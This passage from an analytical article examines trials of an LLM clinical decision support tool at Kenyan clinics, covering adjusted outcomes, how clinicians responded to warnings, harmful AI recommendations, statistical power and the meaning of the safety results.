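| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The raw totals make the tool look harmful because they compare patients at clinic A with patients at clinic B. An adjusted analysis compares patients within each clinic and then combines the results.

The real trial had an imbalance of this kind because it randomised officers, and by chance some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients with AI Consult and 9% of those without. At Kawangware, 329 of 353 patients saw an officer who had AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but this imbalance is the most likely reason. The adjustment also allowed for differences between officers, so a few officers with unusually many failures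 could have contributed.

The adjusted figure, which was the trial's main analysis, is the better guide, but it doesn't establish a benefit. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Clinics with very few failures will therefore tend to have estimates similar to the others, whatever happened there.

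### A thousand red warnings

The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings from the trial, along with what the officers did next:

| Question | Panel's judgement |
|---|---|
| Was the advice sound? | 91.8% safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral, 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree |
| Did the officer follow it? | 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly, 23.2% not at all |
| Was the officer's response justified? | 28.4% yes, 71.6% no |

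The panel judged 918 of the warnings good and 82 neutral or unsafe, but it did not consider most of the officers' responses good. Officers did not follow 232 of the warnings at all. Even if these included all 82 neutral or unsafe warnings, officers disregarded at least 150 good ones.

Partial responses were an even larger part of the problem. The panel judged 716 responses unjustified. Even if those included every case in which an officer followed all or none of the advice, at least 289 of the 573 partial responses must also have been unjustified. An officer might add a missing blood pressure reading but keep an unnecessary antibiotic.

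Discussions of human review mostly worry about automation bias, but AI Consult reverses the roles by checking the clinician. An ignored warning then leaves the patient with the clinician's original mistake. Leaving aside any errors that the AI introduces,

reduction in errors = s × a

where s is the share of the clinicians' errors that the tool flags and a is the share of flagged errors that they then fix. If the tool flagged 40% of errors and clinicians fixed a third of those, errors would fall by 13%, about what the 2025 study found for treatment. Getting clinicians to fix two thirds would double the benefit without any improvement in the model.

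A clinic that knows a prescription is dangerous and dispenses it anyway has had a safety failure, whatever the source of the warning, although ignoring the tool leaves the patient no worse off than if the clinic had never bought it.

Some ignored warnings are not the officer's fault. Some clinicians in the 2025 study wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, so the warning came too late. One complained that the tool flagged injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down. At the start of the study, nearly half of visits began with a red warning, which is often enough to cause alert fatigue.

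The 2025 safety reports included two deaths that Korom and colleagues considered potentially preventable. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse, whose clinician did not have the tool. It was running silently and had raised several red warnings about the heart and lungs that the clinician could not see. The other was an infant with low oxygen. The tool had recommended giving oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw this, because the pop-ups were unreliable in those early weeks. These cases show that a patient might die when a clinician doesn't see a warning. They are weak evidence that the tool can identify patients who will die, because many patients who recovered also had red warnings.

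### Where the 67 harmful recommendations came from

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. These visits were also at Penda, but involved the older version with the button. Of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations, 67 reached the final record. Chen and colleagues, whose audit tested corrections to an AI's decisions, cite this result.

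The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%). Clinicians appeared to adopt 67 of these, 25 fully and 42 partly. They did not act on the other 48, so on this evidence, review by a clinician completely stopped only 42% of the harmful advice.

The physicians rated 78 of the 115 cases as minor concerns and 37 as major, with one physician contributing 10 of the major ones. A later check found that most of the 37 were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. In a case like that, the AI failed to catch the mistake but didn't cause it, since the mistake would appear in the final record even if the clinician had never read the AI's answer. Follow-up found no patients who came to harm as a result.

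The study also reports that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that clinicians preferred harmful advice. The 22% seems to be the 118 visits in which the tool helped to reduce a risk, out of the 547 in which the clinician's first notes contained one. Reducing a risk required the clinician to change a plan, whereas harmful advice could get into the record just by matching the existing plan. The number of visits in which the tool helped to reduce a risk was nearly twice the number in which harmful advice reached the record.

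Advice that clinicians didn't use was again the larger loss. In 362 visits, the clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the AI.

Clinicians' ratings would have revealed little of this. Over a period that included the same three months, Obong'o and colleagues found that clinicians rated 31% of the old version's responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs up. In the 2025 study, clinicians rated 12.5% of the new version's 155,450 responses, and 94.5% of the ratings were positive. Developers who trained a model on these ratings would learn that clinicians liked it, but they would learn little about the harmful advice, because a clinician who recognised it might not rate it, and one who didn't might give it a thumbs up.

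### Why better notes may not show up in patients

The trial could detect only a large change in treatment failure. A standard approximation for the smallest difference that a trial will detect four times out of five is

d = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the failure rate and n is the number of patients in each group. With p at 2% and n at about 4,650, d is roughly 0.8 percentage points, or 40% of all failures. Patients of the same officer also tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information than the formula assumes. The researchers had planned for this to raise the required numbers by half, which pushes d up to about 1 point. AI Consult would have had to halve treatment failure for the trial to detect it reliably.

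The 2025 results give little reason to expect that much. Suppose clinicians' treatment errors caused every treatment failure, and AI Consult prevented 13% of those errors. If the errors it prevented were no more dangerous than the rest, failures would fall by 13%, from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Detecting that would take roughly 65,000 patients in each group. The effect could be larger if the tool is best at catching dangerous errors, but many failures must have other causes, such as an infection that doesn't respond to the right drug, and these would make the effect smaller.

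The trial is therefore weak evidence against a modest benefit. It is also no evidence for one, and there are several reasons why a better record might not lead to a healthier patient:

- Most primary care patients recover anyway. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, makes this point in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.
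- Some benefits take years. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes long after day 14.
- Officers may have improved the notes more than the treatment. Among feverish patients, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with AI Consult and 46% without it. The numbers were small and the difference could be chance, but this more specific test of prescribing shows no sign of the improvement in written plans.
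- Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, so there may have been less to improve than at other clinics.

Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of quality. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate drug sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients probably wanted an antibiotic and went looking for one. A tool that stopped unnecessary prescriptions could therefore raise this rate and make care look worse.

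The trial did find one practical gain, in that antibiotic spending was 15 US cents lower per patient with AI Consult, while the LLM cost 4 cents. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, and it leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the software.

### What "no safety signal" means with 33 serious events

The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, of which 27 were hospitalisations and 6 were deaths. The reviewers judged that AI Consult had caused none of them. In the comparison between groups, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went to hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.94).

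That interval runs from a 70% reduction in the odds to almost a doubling. At the upper end, AI Consult would lead to about 3 more hospitalisations or deaths per 1,000 patients, or more than 1,000 a year at Penda's 400,000 annual visits. Nothing suggests that this is happening, but the trial can't rule it out.

The reviewers' verdict on individual cases is more reassuring, but it can't rule out rare serious harm. If a treatment causes no serious harm in n patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. For 4,693 patients, that is about 1 in 1,600, or some 250 patients a year at Penda. The verdict also relies on reviewers recognising the AI's part in an event, which is fairly easy when the tool recommends the wrong drug but much harder when a green tick reassures an officer who would otherwise have looked again.

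Agweyu and colleagues call LLM assistance "safe" in the trial's abstract, but in the discussion they warn against reading the lack of a difference as proof that care with the tool is as safe as care without it. They estimate that detecting modest effects on rare events such as deaths and hospitalisations would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial also excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral on arrival, so it provides little evidence about the patients for whom a wrong answer would be most dangerous.
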